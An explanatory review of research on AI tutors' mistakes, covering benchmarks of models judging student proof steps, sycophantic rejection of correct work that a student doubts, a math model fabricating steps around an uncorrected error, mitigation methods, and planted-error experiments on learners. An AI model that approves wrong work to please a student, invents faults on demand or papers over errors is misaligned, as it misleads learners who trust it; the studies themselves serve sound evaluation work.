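- **Incorrect steps** don't follow from the earlier statements by the rule that the student names.

Seven language models played the student on 516 unfinished proofs from a university course, and each proposed a next step. Each model then gave feedback on its own proposals under three conditions, which produced 10,836 pairs of solution and feedback. On optimal steps, all seven scored between 94% and 99% on F1, a measure that combines how many cases a model finds with how often its labels are right. They did much worse on the other two groups of steps.

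| Model | Approved incorrect steps | Rejected valid alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.6% | 17.1% |
| Mistral Large | 54.4% | 26.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 30.0% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.7% | 38.6% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 28.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5% | 91.1% |

Llama caught almost every incorrect step, but only because it rejected nearly every step that differed from the expected one. Gemini and DeepSeek instead approved most steps.

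In one case the proof contained the statement "if not B, then not N". The simulated student concluded "if B, then not N" and called this the contrapositive. The actual contrapositive, an equivalent statement formed by swapping and negating both halves, is "if N, then B". The model had the correct next step for comparison but still praised the student for recognising the contrapositive. A real student who made this mistake would probably have kept making it.

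These rates may overstate how often the models would approve students' wrong steps in real classrooms. Each model judged steps it had proposed, and a model that applies a rule wrongly in a step is likely to apply it wrongly again when giving feedback. All seven models are also well behind today's best. But students and language models make some of the same mistakes, so the problem wouldn't disappear if people supplied the wrong steps.

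#### Why this falls hardest on students who make mistakes

A tutor that judges correct steps reliably and incorrect ones unreliably gives its most accurate feedback to the students who need it least. Suppose a tutor never rejects a correct step and approves 28.7% of incorrect ones, as GPT-4.1 did. A student who gets 10% of her steps wrong receives false approval on about 2.9% of her steps. A student who gets half of his steps wrong receives it on about 14.4%, five times as often, and is also less likely to notice the tutor's errors.

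A school that looks only at overall accuracy can miss this. If a class gets 90% of its steps right, the same tutor will judge 97% of all steps correctly, and the school might reasonably conclude that it works well.

The effect is less predictable when an AI tutor rejects a valid alternative. Strong students may encounter this error more often because they are more likely to find an unexpected method, but they can also defend their method. A weaker student who stumbles on a valid but roundabout step may abandon it and conclude that he has misunderstood the rule.

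### Solving a problem and diagnosing a student's work

Current models solve school mathematics far better than those of 2023. By 2024, the open model Llama 3.1 405B solved 96.8% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems. Early tutors were much weaker. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that 59% of ChatGPT's feedback in a set of maths tutoring dialogues was incorrect. Early tests of a chatbot for criminal-law students at the University of Wollongong in Australia found errors in about half of its conversations on long crime scenarios, and in far fewer when the questions were short.

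A model that can solve a problem may still fail to find the mistake in a student's solution. Solving the problem requires only one method that works, but to diagnose the student's work, the model has to follow a method it might not have chosen, find the first step that goes wrong, and avoid counting later steps as separate mistakes when they are wrong only because of that one.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave models incorrect solutions to grade-school math problems and asked for the first wrong step. Llama 3.1 405B, which could solve nearly all problems of this kind, found that step 49.9% of the time, compared with 18.3% for a random guess. When it was also given the correct solution, it found the step 62.4% of the time. Across the models, solving a problem was only weakly related to locating the error.

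Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model with extra training in mathematics, did particularly badly. When the researchers asked it to correct a student's solution, it often left the first mistake in place and made up further steps to reach the right final answer. It could solve the same step correctly when given the problem alone.

*TutorGym* (2025) tested models from 2024 on exercises from existing tutoring programs and found a similar weakness. In ten areas of mathematics, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised 81% of correct student steps but only 25% of incorrect ones. GPT-4o recognised 28% of correct steps and 43% of incorrect ones. A coin toss would have scored 50% on both, so neither model reliably distinguished right steps from wrong ones. They differed mainly in that Claude approved more steps, both right and wrong.

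#### The newest models

The best models of late 2026 have largely closed this gap, at least on well-defined problems. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 named models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up bridges and roofs. Engineering students calculate the force in each bar, so every problem has an exact answer. The study separately measured whether models could solve the problem, find a planted mistake in a student's solution, and stand by a correct solution that the student believed was wrong.

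All 13 models noticed the error and named the right step in at least 90% of cases, including models that often failed to solve the problems themselves. These rates are an upper limit on how well they would do in practice, because the solutions were neatly typed in numbered steps and each solution had only one mistake, nearly always in the first or second step. A photographed page of a struggling student's handwriting may contain several mistakes, missing steps and a change of method halfway through.

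The models differed much more when the student doubted correct work. In this test, the student claimed that friends, professors and the answer key all had a different result, asked where the mistake was, and told the model not to say the work looked right.

| Model | Solved the problem | Confirmed correct work that the student doubted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
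| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost as many problems as GPT-6 Astra but rejected correct work far more often. Models may have rejected some correct work because they couldn't solve the problem themselves, so Apostolakis and colleagues also analyzed just the problems each model had solved on its own. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution to 1.6% of the problems it had solved, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so for half of its own.

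The researchers didn't ask about correct work neutrally, so they can't tell whether the tutor was giving in to the student or tends to find fault in general. The student's message is also unusually forceful, because it claims that the answer key disagrees with a correct solution, which few real students could truthfully say. Still, students with little confidence are probably more likely to doubt correct work, and a tutor that invents a mistake to satisfy them would confirm their low opinion of themselves.

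The choice of model therefore makes a large difference. A school that pays for a leading model and a student who uses a free one may have very different tutors, although Apostolakis and colleagues didn't record what each model costs.

### Ways to lower the error rate

A lower error rate should help struggling students most, because they catch the fewest errors. With the numbers used earlier, cutting the rate from 10% to 2% raises the value of a question from 0.73 to 0.95 for the struggling student and from 0.82 to 0.96 for the strong one, which narrows the gap between them from 0.09 to 0.01. Warnings and hedged wording leave the errors in place and are meant to help students notice them.

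#### Adding instructions around the chatbot

The easiest method is to tell the model to be more careful. Liu and colleagues wrote six prompts, one for each failure that had affected more than 10% of conversations, and added them to the teacher's instructions. The prompt about incorrect content asked the model to base its claims on evidence it could see, check its calculations and say when it lacked the information to answer. They also added a stored list of what the teacher wanted the student to do, and an opening in which the chatbot introduced itself.

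They tested this package with 200 American college students and the ten most used chatbots from EduWild. Half the students got the original version and half got the version with the additions. Each student role-played someone taking the course and chatted for at least three minutes.

Incorrect content fell from 10.3% of conversations to 2.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 2.6 to 14.1 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Other failures fell too:

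- **Too much material at once** fell from 39.7% to 7.6%.
- **Several questions in one message** fell from 27.7% to 1.1%.
- **Skipped steps** fell from 43.9% to 32.2% and remained the most common of the six.

However, the share of conversations in which the chatbot gave away the answer too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. With only 100 students in each group, this could be chance, but it is a plausible side effect because a chatbot instructed to ask fewer questions and keep its replies manageable may give the answer sooner. Getting answers early could cancel the benefit for a student who copies them. In the example above, the struggling student's improvement would disappear if each right answer taught him about 22% less than before.

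The trial can't show whether this happened, because Liu and colleagues didn't measure learning. The students also had no real coursework at stake. Four of the ten chatbots answered questions about syllabuses, and the models could see the names of attached course files but not their contents. Some of the errors that the prompts prevented may therefore have been guesses about attendance rules or deadlines, which matter less here than mistakes in algebra. Since the students received all the additions together, the trial doesn't show which ones prevented errors.

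#### Checking the student's solution first

An AI tutor usually judges the student's work and writes its reply in a single pass. In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) split this between two models. The first checks the student's solution for errors, and the second uses the results to write the reply.

Researchers collected 1,002 solutions to word problems and had teachers mark the first wrong step in the incorrect ones. They then tried several kinds of error report. One gave the number of the faulty step, and another described the mistake in words. A third matched the steps in the student's solution to steps of similar meaning in a correct one and listed what was missing or extra. If a problem asks for the total price of 4 boxes of 6 pens at £2 each, and the student multiplies 6 by £2 and stops, this comparison would show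 that the step with the 4 boxes is missing. The model replying to the student could then ask about the boxes instead of giving general advice to check the multiplication.

Teachers who rated the replies found that those based on such reports were more often correct and addressed the student's actual mistake more closely. The benefit was much larger when the report was right. A wrong report can lead the second model to address a mistake the student never made, so the method depends on the same diagnostic skill that many models lacked.

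Srivatsa and colleagues improved that skill by asking the model to rewrite the correct solution in the student's style, changing only what was necessary, and then compare the student's work with the rewritten version. On more advanced problems, Llama 3.1 405B found the first wrong step 24% of the time without a correct solution, 40% with the ordinary one and 48% with the rewritten one. The method needs a correct solution, which is easy to supply for set exercises but not for whatever a student types.

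#### Asking a second model to check the reply

A developer can also have another model review the tutor's reply before the student sees it. Yasir, Tithi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Verification Hurts*, using the same logic proofs and the same seven models. They measured how often a simulated student reached the best next step after one round of feedback under three arrangements. The basic tutor received only the next step. A "teacher" also received the rule and statements that justify that step. A "judge" had the same information as the teacher and could correct the basic tutor's feedback.

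With GPT-4.1, the simulated student succeeded 43% of the time with the basic tutor, 61% with the teacher and 75% with the judge. With DeepSeek-R1, a better tutor to begin with, the figures were 77%, 84% and 80%. The researchers conclude that checking helps when the first tutor is unreliable and does harm when that tutor is already good.

The "harm" from review depends on the comparison. DeepSeek's judge did about 4 points worse than its teacher, but 3 points better than the basic tutor whose feedback it was checking. Gemini's judge did 6 points worse than its teacher and 1 point worse than its basic tutor. So the stronger models gained more from having the full solution at the start than from a later review. People also rated some of the reviewed feedback as too abstract to act on.

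A second model is a weak safeguard if it tends to accept the first model's feedback. In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, the judge models often repeated the errors in the feedback they were supposed to check. They may do better if they assess the student's work before they see the tutor's feedback, but neither study tested this.

#### Leaving the verdict to rules

Developers can also have a program with fixed rules decide whether the student's work is right, and use the language model only to explain the verdict in conversation. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) recommends that software in programming courses compile, run and test the student's code, and that the model only put the results into words. Yasir and colleagues recommend a similar division for logic, with their list of valid steps used to decide whether the student's work is right.

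The case for this is strong where a computer can check the work exactly. A model that receives the verdict "this step doesn't follow" is much less likely to praise the step by mistake. In the statistics exam, a simple numerical check would have accepted 0.3021 euros as equivalent to about 30 cents. But the evidence is mostly indirect. Yasir and colleagues showed that language models judge steps badly, but didn't build or test the combined tutor they propose.

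Checking answers with fixed rules also has limits. Code can pass every test and still rest on a misunderstanding, and no program can list all the good answers to an essay question. Even when the verdict is correct, the model's explanation of it may be wrong. The method suits algebra, logic and programming exercises much better than open questions such as "why does this work?", which lost students may most need to ask.

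#### Using the course's own material

An AI tutor's reply can be true in general but wrong for the course. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* tested a feedback tool on model solutions from a first-year course. The tool's comments were mostly correct, and most of the problems it raised came from missing context. For example, it had no information about which earlier results students could use or how the course numbered its axioms. It also criticised one solution for a reason that applies only if infinity counts as a number, which the course didn't assume. Giving the tool the lecture notes could prevent some of these false alarms.

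Giving an AI tutor solutions or course materials wouldn't prevent every error. GPT-4 had the official solutions when it made its errors on the statistics exam. In the logic benchmark, giving a model the full solution made almost no difference to how well it classified students' steps. In EduWild, 32 of the 35 chatbots had at least one course file attached. Such material helps most when an error comes from missing information, and much less when the model has the right answer but misreads the student's work.

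A person can catch some of those misreadings by reviewing each message before the student sees it. In a supervised classroom trial of Google's LearnLM, the error rate was only 0.1%. But a student who asks a chatbot for help at home usually has no reviewer.

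## Experiments that planted errors in a tutor's answers

Audits show how often AI tutors are wrong. To learn how wrong answers affect students, researchers have deliberately put mistakes into a tutor's replies and measured how learners did afterwards. The results conflict. In one experiment, false answers cut learners' accuracy on practice problems by half or more. In another, learners whose feedback was always wrong still learned more than learners who received no feedback.

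### Why researchers plant errors

Suppose a school finds in its chatbot's records that pupils who received a wrong reply scored 15 points lower on the next test than pupils who didn't. The wrong replies may have caused the gap, but those pupils may already have been weaker and might have scored just as low with a perfect tutor. GPT-4's feedback on the statistics exam was faulty about four times as often when the student's answer was wrong, so the students who received faulty feedback were probably weaker on average.

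Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who receives the wrong replies. The groups then start out with about the same knowledge and motivation, so a large difference in later scores almost certainly comes from the replies. Because the researchers planted the errors, they also know where each one is and can count how many learners notice it.

Researchers can't randomly assign how much a learner already knows, though. An experiment may show that errors hurt people with low prior knowledge more than others, but those people may also be less confident or use the tutor differently, and either difference could explain the result.

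The method also means deceiving people who came to learn. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), researchers gave students false marks from an autograder, a program that grades written answers. They and their university's ethics board judged that the experiment would do no more harm than the students' own course, where the real autograder already made mistakes. The exercises carried no credit, and at the end the researchers told everyone which marks had been set in advance, though they admitted they couldn't be sure everyone in the online version would pay attention.

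That reasoning is harder to apply to a 12-year-old who has been failing maths for years. A child can't consent alone, and a debriefing may not remove a false rule once the child has learned it. Researchers are therefore least free to test the pupils who cause the most concern. Adults are the safer choice, and Li's (2025) dissertation on autograders and chatbots, *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, included only adult learners.

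### False answers from a statistics chatbot

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 177 college students and adult learners on introductory statistics. They built a chatbot and placed it in a learning environment similar to an online course, where participants worked through practice problems and could ask it for help whenever they liked. The researchers had programmed some of its answers to contain a specific false statement about the topic.

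Participants had more help in catching these errors than most students have at home. They could consult an online textbook and search the web. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from the university where Li works. Participants who saw errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% of the same problems for a group that saw none.

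#### Reporting and noticing

A learner who has a vague doubt about an answer may look in the textbook and carry on without reporting the error. In the autograder experiment, 17 of the 36 people who had a similar button admitted that they hadn't reported every mistake they noticed. The 15% is therefore better read as a minimum detection rate.

The practice scores give a rough upper limit on the share of learners who noticed the errors. Suppose that everyone who noticed did as well as the group without errors, at about 63%, and that everyone else got every problem wrong. An overall average of 27.5% would then mean that 44% had noticed (27.5 / 63). The true limit could be higher, since a beginner may realise that an answer is wrong and still not know how to solve the problem. But given these scores, it seems unlikely that most learners noticed the errors and corrected them.

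Some participants said they checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already knew. This works reasonably well for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may know nothing that conflicts with the answer. Others were new to the topic and assumed the chatbot knew better. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) also mentions mental overload and a preference for short-term gains as reasons learners miss errors.

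Participants who trusted the chatbot less more often reported its errors correctly. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar pattern outside tutoring, in an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot. People who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to reach the right answer after it had given a wrong one. People who knew more about chatbots were more likely to reach it.

#### Who lost most

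Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell more in different groups, people with low prior knowledge and women. Stevens News doesn't give the size of these differences or explain why women's scores fell more.

Low prior knowledge is linked to the fall in scores but not to reporting, which is odd given how participants described their checking. Knowledgeable learners may have missed the errors too but depended on them less. Suppose a chatbot tells learners that the median is halfway between the smallest and largest values. Someone who has found many medians may skim past this, put the numbers in order and take the middle one out of habit. A newcomer without that habit would use the false rule. In the formula for gains and losses, both learners would have the same detection rate, *d*, but the newcomer would have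 a larger loss, *L*.

Weaker learners' scores may also have fallen further because the chatbot's correct answers had helped them more. Participants had the chatbot while they solved the problems, so its correct answers could have lifted weaker learners close to the level of stronger ones. For example, a strong learner might score 50% alone and a weak learner 25%, while both might score 63% with a correct chatbot. If a wrong answer only removed that help, the strong learner's score would fall 13 points and the weak learner's 38, even though neither had learned anything false.

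A test without the chatbot could separate these explanations. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that undetected errors harmed "learning outcomes and self-efficacy", where self-efficacy is learners' belief in their own ability to succeed. But they don't say there how they measured learning, and the scores that Stevens News reports are all from practice problems. Those scores show that the errors made learners' work worse, but it's unclear whether learners still believed the false statements after the chatbot was gone.

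Li and colleagues also call the setting quasi-experimental, meaning the comparison was not fully randomized, and they used statistical modelling to estimate the effects of the errors. Participants chose what to ask and when, so some of the gap could reflect differences in how they used the chatbot, but a gap of at least 30 points is hard to explain entirely that way.

Li suggests that teachers might keep such chatbots away from students who are new to a concept and introduce them later, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test. This would protect the students least able to catch errors. But it would also withhold explanations when struggling students most want them, and some students never quite learn the basics.

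### Wrong work marked right, and right work marked wrong

The autograder experiment did include a later test. Li and colleagues ran the experiment in 2021 in an introductory computing course for about 600 students at the University of Illinois. The exercises showed students a few lines of Python and asked them to describe in plain English what the code did. The course's autograder, a simple statistical program rather than a large language model, marked each description right or wrong, then showed some model answers. Its marks were about 87% accurate, roughly the same as the teaching assistants'.

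The final analysis covers 36 students who took part online and 29 who worked through the exercises with an interviewer. In the practice round, two problems were always marked right and two were always marked wrong, whatever the student wrote. Students then answered slightly altered versions with no feedback. For instance, if the original code picked out even numbers, the new version might pick out odd ones.

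The researchers couldn't make a student write a wrong answer, so the autograder's "right" was an error for some students and correct for others. Among students who had written a wrong answer, they therefore compared those whose answer the autograder approved with those whose answer it rejected, adjusting for the student, the problem, problem order and the student's confidence. They made the same comparison for right answers. The table gives the estimated chance of answering the altered problem correctly.

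| Practice answer | Mark | Interviews | Online survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Wrong | Right (error) | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| Right | Right | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| Right | Wrong (error) | 61.7% | 36.3% |

Approving wrong work did harm in both settings. After false approvals, students gave 91 wrong answers to the altered problems, and 60% of these repeated the original mistake or added new ones. The harm therefore lasted at least until later in the same session. Li and colleagues also cite a 2015 experiment by Jason Hirst and Florence DiGennaro Reed in which people who had received inaccurate feedback did not start learning immediately when the feedback became accurate.

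Rejecting correct answers clearly harmed students only in the online survey. The drop there was large, about 31 points, but it rests on only 19 cases. The harm was also of a different kind, because across both settings students still understood the code in 22 of the 23 wrong answers they gave after an unfair rejection. Most had reworded a good description until it was too vague to earn the mark. The interviewees may have avoided this because they had to explain aloud why they thought their answer was right or wrong.

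#### Why students accepted false approval

Students who gave a wrong answer spent less time on the feedback when the autograder marked their answer correct. Online, they would have spent an average of about 4.8 seconds on the feedback if their answers had been correctly marked wrong, and being marked correct reduced that by 1.4 seconds. One interviewee noticed the mistake by reading the model answers, but usually skipped them after a good mark.

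Reading the feedback didn't always help students notice their mistakes either. Many interviewees looked at the model answers, decided that their own was "similar" and moved on, even when their answer described the code wrongly. The false mark discouraged them from using the correct information in front of them. The effect could be worse when a chatbot praises a wrong answer, because it often provides no model answer for comparison.

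Students also expected the less harmful mistake to be more common. On average, they thought the autograder would approve about one wrong answer in ten and reject about one right answer in three. The course's teachers gave priority to avoiding unfair rejections, because students' annoyance at these was much easier to see than the harm from false approval. Li and colleagues recommend instead that a tutor meant to help students master the material should err toward rejecting good work rather than approving bad work, provided the marks carry little weight. But repeated unfair rejections could persuade a discouraged student to give up, a risk the experiment didn't measure.

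#### Lower-performing students were not hurt more

Li and colleagues found no evidence for their expectation that false approval would do the most damage to lower-performing students. In the online survey, the estimated chance of a correct later answer fell from 45% to 19% for higher performers and from 24% to 11% for lower performers. The groups did not differ significantly in any of the other comparisons of harm.

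Part of the explanation may be that lower performers had a lower chance of success to begin with, so it could not drop as far. Relative to where each group started, the drops were nearly the same, at 58% for higher performers and 54% for lower performers. About two-thirds of participants expected an A in the course. The lower-performing group was everyone else, and they expected a B or a C, so they were not doing especially badly.

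Lower performers seemed slightly better at recognising false approval, noticing it an estimated 28% of the time online, compared with 18% for higher performers. Li and colleagues suspect that higher performers believed the mark more readily because they were more confident in their wrong answers. This would qualify the idea that weak students are the easiest to fool, since a student who expects to be wrong may be suspicious of praise. But online participants reported only two of the 52 false approvals they received, so the estimates must depend heavily on the statistical model and the interviews.

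Lower performers also benefited less from noticing the mistake. When both groups recognised a false approval, higher performers were more likely to answer the later problem correctly. One interviewee, who got every problem wrong, said they didn't know enough to judge the autograder and agreed with it by default. Reading the model answers didn't help this student much either, and they wanted to talk the problem through with a tutor who understood it. Labelling every error would only partly help a student like this.

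### Wrong feedback that did better than no feedback

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) reported a much more reassuring result in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and had them solve twelve mathematics problems on an online tutoring platform. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model, a second received feedback that contained errors half the time, a third received feedback that always contained errors, and a fourth received no feedback.

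Learners answered the same two test questions before and after each lesson. Those who received only accurate feedback improved more than those who received none, and so did those who received only wrong feedback. The learners given only wrong feedback also spent more time on the work and were more confused. Steinbach and colleagues do not report a significant gain for the group whose feedback was half wrong.

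Learners who received more errors rated the feedback as less accurate, so at least some of them noticed something was wrong. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners spotted the mistakes, spent longer thinking about them and learned from the effort, which resembles the theory behind erroneous worked examples. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign thinking time, so the extra time may have been a sign of confusion rather than the cause of the learning.

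Learners with high prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to how the feedback affected learning. Taken at face value, this suggests that wrong feedback did not harm weaker learners more than stronger ones.

The abstract is inconsistent about whether learners found the feedback useful, so neither of its two accounts is reliable. According to one sentence, the group that received only wrong feedback rated it more useful than did the groups that received accurate or half-wrong feedback. According to a later sentence, usefulness fell as errors increased.

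### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in much more than their results.

| | Statistics chatbot | Autograder | Maths feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learners** | 177 | 65 | 252 |
| **What was wrong** | Statements in the chatbot's answers | The mark, but not the model answers | Half or all of the feedback |
| **Compared with** | Correct answers | Correct marks | No feedback |
| **Scores came from** | Practice problems | Altered problems without feedback | The same questions before and after |
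| **Effect on weaker learners** | Larger fall | Similar or smaller fall | No significant difference |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different comparison groups. Li and colleagues compared wrong answers with right ones, while Steinbach and colleagues got their striking result by comparing wrong feedback with none. Both results can be true if correct help is best, wrong help is second and no help is worst. The abstract from Steinbach and colleagues reports no direct test of wholly wrong feedback against accurate feedback, so it doesn't show that the two were equally good.

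It is still surprising that wholly wrong feedback should be better than nothing. In the formula that includes what a caught error teaches, a tutor that is always wrong has an error rate of 1, and the value of a question becomes:

*V* = *db* − (1 − *d*)*L*

This is positive only if *b*, the value of a caught error, is more than (1 − *d*)/*d* times *L*. A learner who notices 15% of errors would have to learn 5.7 times as much from each caught error as she loses from each missed one. A learner who notices 60% would need to learn only 0.67 times as much. The maths learners may therefore have caught many of the errors, or the errors they missed may have done little damage, or the wrong feedback may still have contained something useful, such as the name of the right method beside a faulty calculation.

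#### How easy the errors were to spot

The maths learners probably caught more errors than the statistics learners. They gave lower accuracy ratings as errors increased, while the statistics learners left most errors unreported. A learner can sometimes catch a wrong maths solution by putting the answer back into the question, but can't check a false definition of a statistical term that way. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because a low accuracy rating doesn't show which errors a learner spotted. She may have sensed that the feedback was unreliable and still believed much of it.

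#### Whether the learner had already tried the problem

The maths learners received feedback on problems they had worked on, so they could compare it with their own answers. A statistics learner could ask the chatbot about something she had never thought about, so the first answer she saw might be false.

Trying the problem first isn't enough protection by itself, because the autograder's students had done so and false approval still harmed them. Whether the feedback disagrees with the attempt seems to matter more. Online, students with a right answer spent a median of 14 seconds on the feedback when the autograder rejected their answer and 4 seconds when it approved. False approval gave students a reason to move on without looking closely. Wrong feedback may therefore be fairly safe when it contradicts a student, but much less so when it agrees with him.

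#### A tutor that is always wrong

Learners can work out that a tutor is useless if it is wrong often enough. Suppose a learner has a 15% chance of catching each error, independently of the others. Her chance of having caught at least one is 62% after six wrong replies and 86% (1 − 0.85¹²) after twelve. If only one of twelve replies is wrong, her chance of catching it is 15%. Once she has caught an error or two, she may start to check everything, or ignore the tutor and think for herself.

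Students rarely get this warning from a real tutor. In EduWild, about one conversation in ten contained incorrect content, so most of what students saw gave them reason to trust the tutor. The always-wrong group is therefore a poor guide to what happens in classrooms. The half-wrong group is closer, although still far from typical, and its results were less encouraging. A learner who gets both good and bad feedback has to judge each piece separately, which is harder than dismissing it all. But with about 63 people in each group, the half-wrong group's weaker result could also be due to chance.

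#### The same questions twice

Steinbach and colleagues asked the same questions before and after each lesson. People often do better on a question the second time, but this can't explain the advantage over no feedback, because the group without feedback also saw the questions twice. Repeating questions could still hide some harm, because a learner may remember how she solved a question and get it right again, even though she would apply a false rule to a new one. The autograder experiment used altered questions, so it was more likely to detect such harm.

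Two questions per lesson also give only a rough measure of prior knowledge, because a learner who knows the topic can slip on one and a learner who doesn't can guess correctly. Learners can therefore seem stronger or weaker than they are, which makes it harder to find any difference in how the tutor's errors affect strong and weak learners.

#### Too few learners to see who was hurt more

Even with a perfect pre-test, 252 people would be too few to rule out an important difference between strong and weak learners. With 63 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/63), or 0.18 standard deviations. The true difference would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.5 standard deviations, for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

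To test whether wrong feedback hurts weak learners more, researchers must split both groups by prior knowledge and compare the effect of errors on weak learners with the effect on strong ones. This leaves four groups of about 31 or 32 people. The standard error doubles to 0.36, and the smallest difference the study could reliably detect rises to 1 standard deviation, which is very large in education. If errors harmed weak learners by half a standard deviation more than strong ones, a study of this size would usually miss the difference. Detecting it reliably would take about four times as many people.

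The maths experiment may have missed extra harm to weak learners because it had low statistical power. Low power doesn't explain why learners did better with wrong feedback than with none, since that result was significant. The different comparison groups and the unusual situation of having a tutor that is always wrong probably explain more of the conflict. This ranking is a judgement, because no experiment has varied these features one at a time.

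### How far the claim of greater harm holds

One of the three experiments directly supports the claim that tutor errors hurt struggling students more. When the statistics chatbot gave false answers, adults with low prior knowledge lost more accuracy on practice problems than adults who knew more. That result may not extend to what they remembered later. The maths experiment found no such difference in learning but was too small to exclude one. In one setting of the autograder experiment, errors hurt higher performers more, possibly because lower performers had less room to do worse.

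The evidence on whether weaker learners are worse at judging tutors is also mixed. Prior knowledge helped the maths learners recognise wrong feedback, but the lower performers in the computing course appeared slightly more alert to false approval than their classmates. Prior knowledge of a topic and grades in a course are different measures, and a B student near the end of a programming course is a poor proxy for a teenager who has never understood fractions.

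The evidence is stronger that errors harm learners in general, and that false approval is especially harmful because it removes the reason to look again. Struggling students give tutors more wrong work to approve. A student who gets half of his steps wrong would receive false approval from the same tutor five times as often as one who gets a tenth wrong. Suppose each false approval lowers the struggling student's result on a later problem by 13 points and the stronger student's by 26, as in the online autograder survey. The struggling student would still lose two and a half times as many points in total over the same number of steps.

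## Experiments and conversation records: which students follow wrong advice

The planted-error experiments showed that wrong answers can hurt learners, but most were too small to show which learners they hurt more. Other researchers have studied who accepts wrong advice. Some ran experiments in which they knew which advice was wrong, and others examined records of students' conversations with chatbots. Lack of knowledge predicts who follows wrong advice less consistently than one might expect. Trust in the chatbot is more clearly linked to following wrong advice, though students may trust it partly because they missed its errors.

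### Knowledge and the use of good advice

Pitts and colleagues looked for traits that predict each kind of reliance. Before starting the 14 Python problems, the 50 undergraduates rated their programming literacy, meaning how well they understood basic concepts and other people's code. They rated their programming self-efficacy and their need for cognition, which is enjoyment of effortful thinking. They also answered questions about their knowledge of AI, general trust in it and worries about it. After the problems, they rated how much they trusted the chatbot they had used and how satisfied they were with it.

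The table shows the main correlations, which can run from −1 to 1. A dash means that the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Students' rating | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming self-efficacy (before) | 0.33 | – | −0.31 |
| Programming literacy (before) | 0.37 | – | −0.44 |
| Need for cognition (before) | 0.37 | – | −0.31 |
| Trust in the chatbot (after) | −0.30 | 0.44 | – |
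| Satisfaction with the chatbot (after) | −0.29 | 0.35 | – |

The first column seems to show that students who knew more were better at telling good advice from bad. But the appropriate reliance score combines two skills. If *U* is the share of the eight good recommendations that a student rejected, and *O* is the share of the six bad ones that she followed, her score is:

*A* = 1 − (8*U* + 6*O*) / 14

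A student who accepts three more good recommendations gains 3/14, or 21 percentage points, without catching any more errors. Literacy, self-efficacy and need for cognition were each associated with a lower *U*, but none was significantly associated with *O*. The better programmers therefore seem to have differed from the others mainly in recognising good advice.

That still takes judgement. If they had simply been more willing to accept any advice, they would have followed more bad advice too, and there is no sign that they did. The result also suggests that weaker students may do worse because they turn down correct help.

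Pitts and colleagues' study does not rule out that knowledge protects students from wrong advice. With 50 students, a true correlation of 0.3 would fail to reach statistical significance about 44% of the time, and each student's score is rough because it is based on only six bad recommendations. The study also relied on students' ratings of their own literacy, and weak programmers may not know how weak they are. It left out complete beginners, since everyone in it had used Python before.

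Any one of the significant correlations could be a fluke, though it is unlikely that they all are. Ten survey measures and three kinds of reliance make 30 correlations. Chance alone would push one or two of them past the usual 5% threshold, and twelve passed it. A strict correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would leave only the correlations of literacy with underreliance and trust with overreliance significant.

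### Trust in the chatbot

Students who followed more bad advice tended to trust the chatbot more afterwards. Given the sample size, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.19 and 0.64. Pitts and colleagues suggest a "false-confidence loop", in which a student accepts a suggestion, feels satisfied, trusts the chatbot more and checks the next suggestion less.

However, this trust was measured after the task, so a simpler explanation is that missing the errors may have led students to trust the chatbot. A student who spots a missing bracket in the chatbot's code has a reason to trust it less, while one who misses every error thinks it was right 14 times out of 14. General trust in AI, which the students rated beforehand, did not predict overreliance. This fits the simpler explanation, although the sample was small enough that the study could have missed a real link.

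*The Decision to Verify* has a larger sample, 199 adults who answered six factual questions with a chatbot's help. For each person, the chatbot gave wrong answers to three questions chosen at random. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Some people saw the right answer, bottlenose dolphins, and others saw Asian elephants. Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

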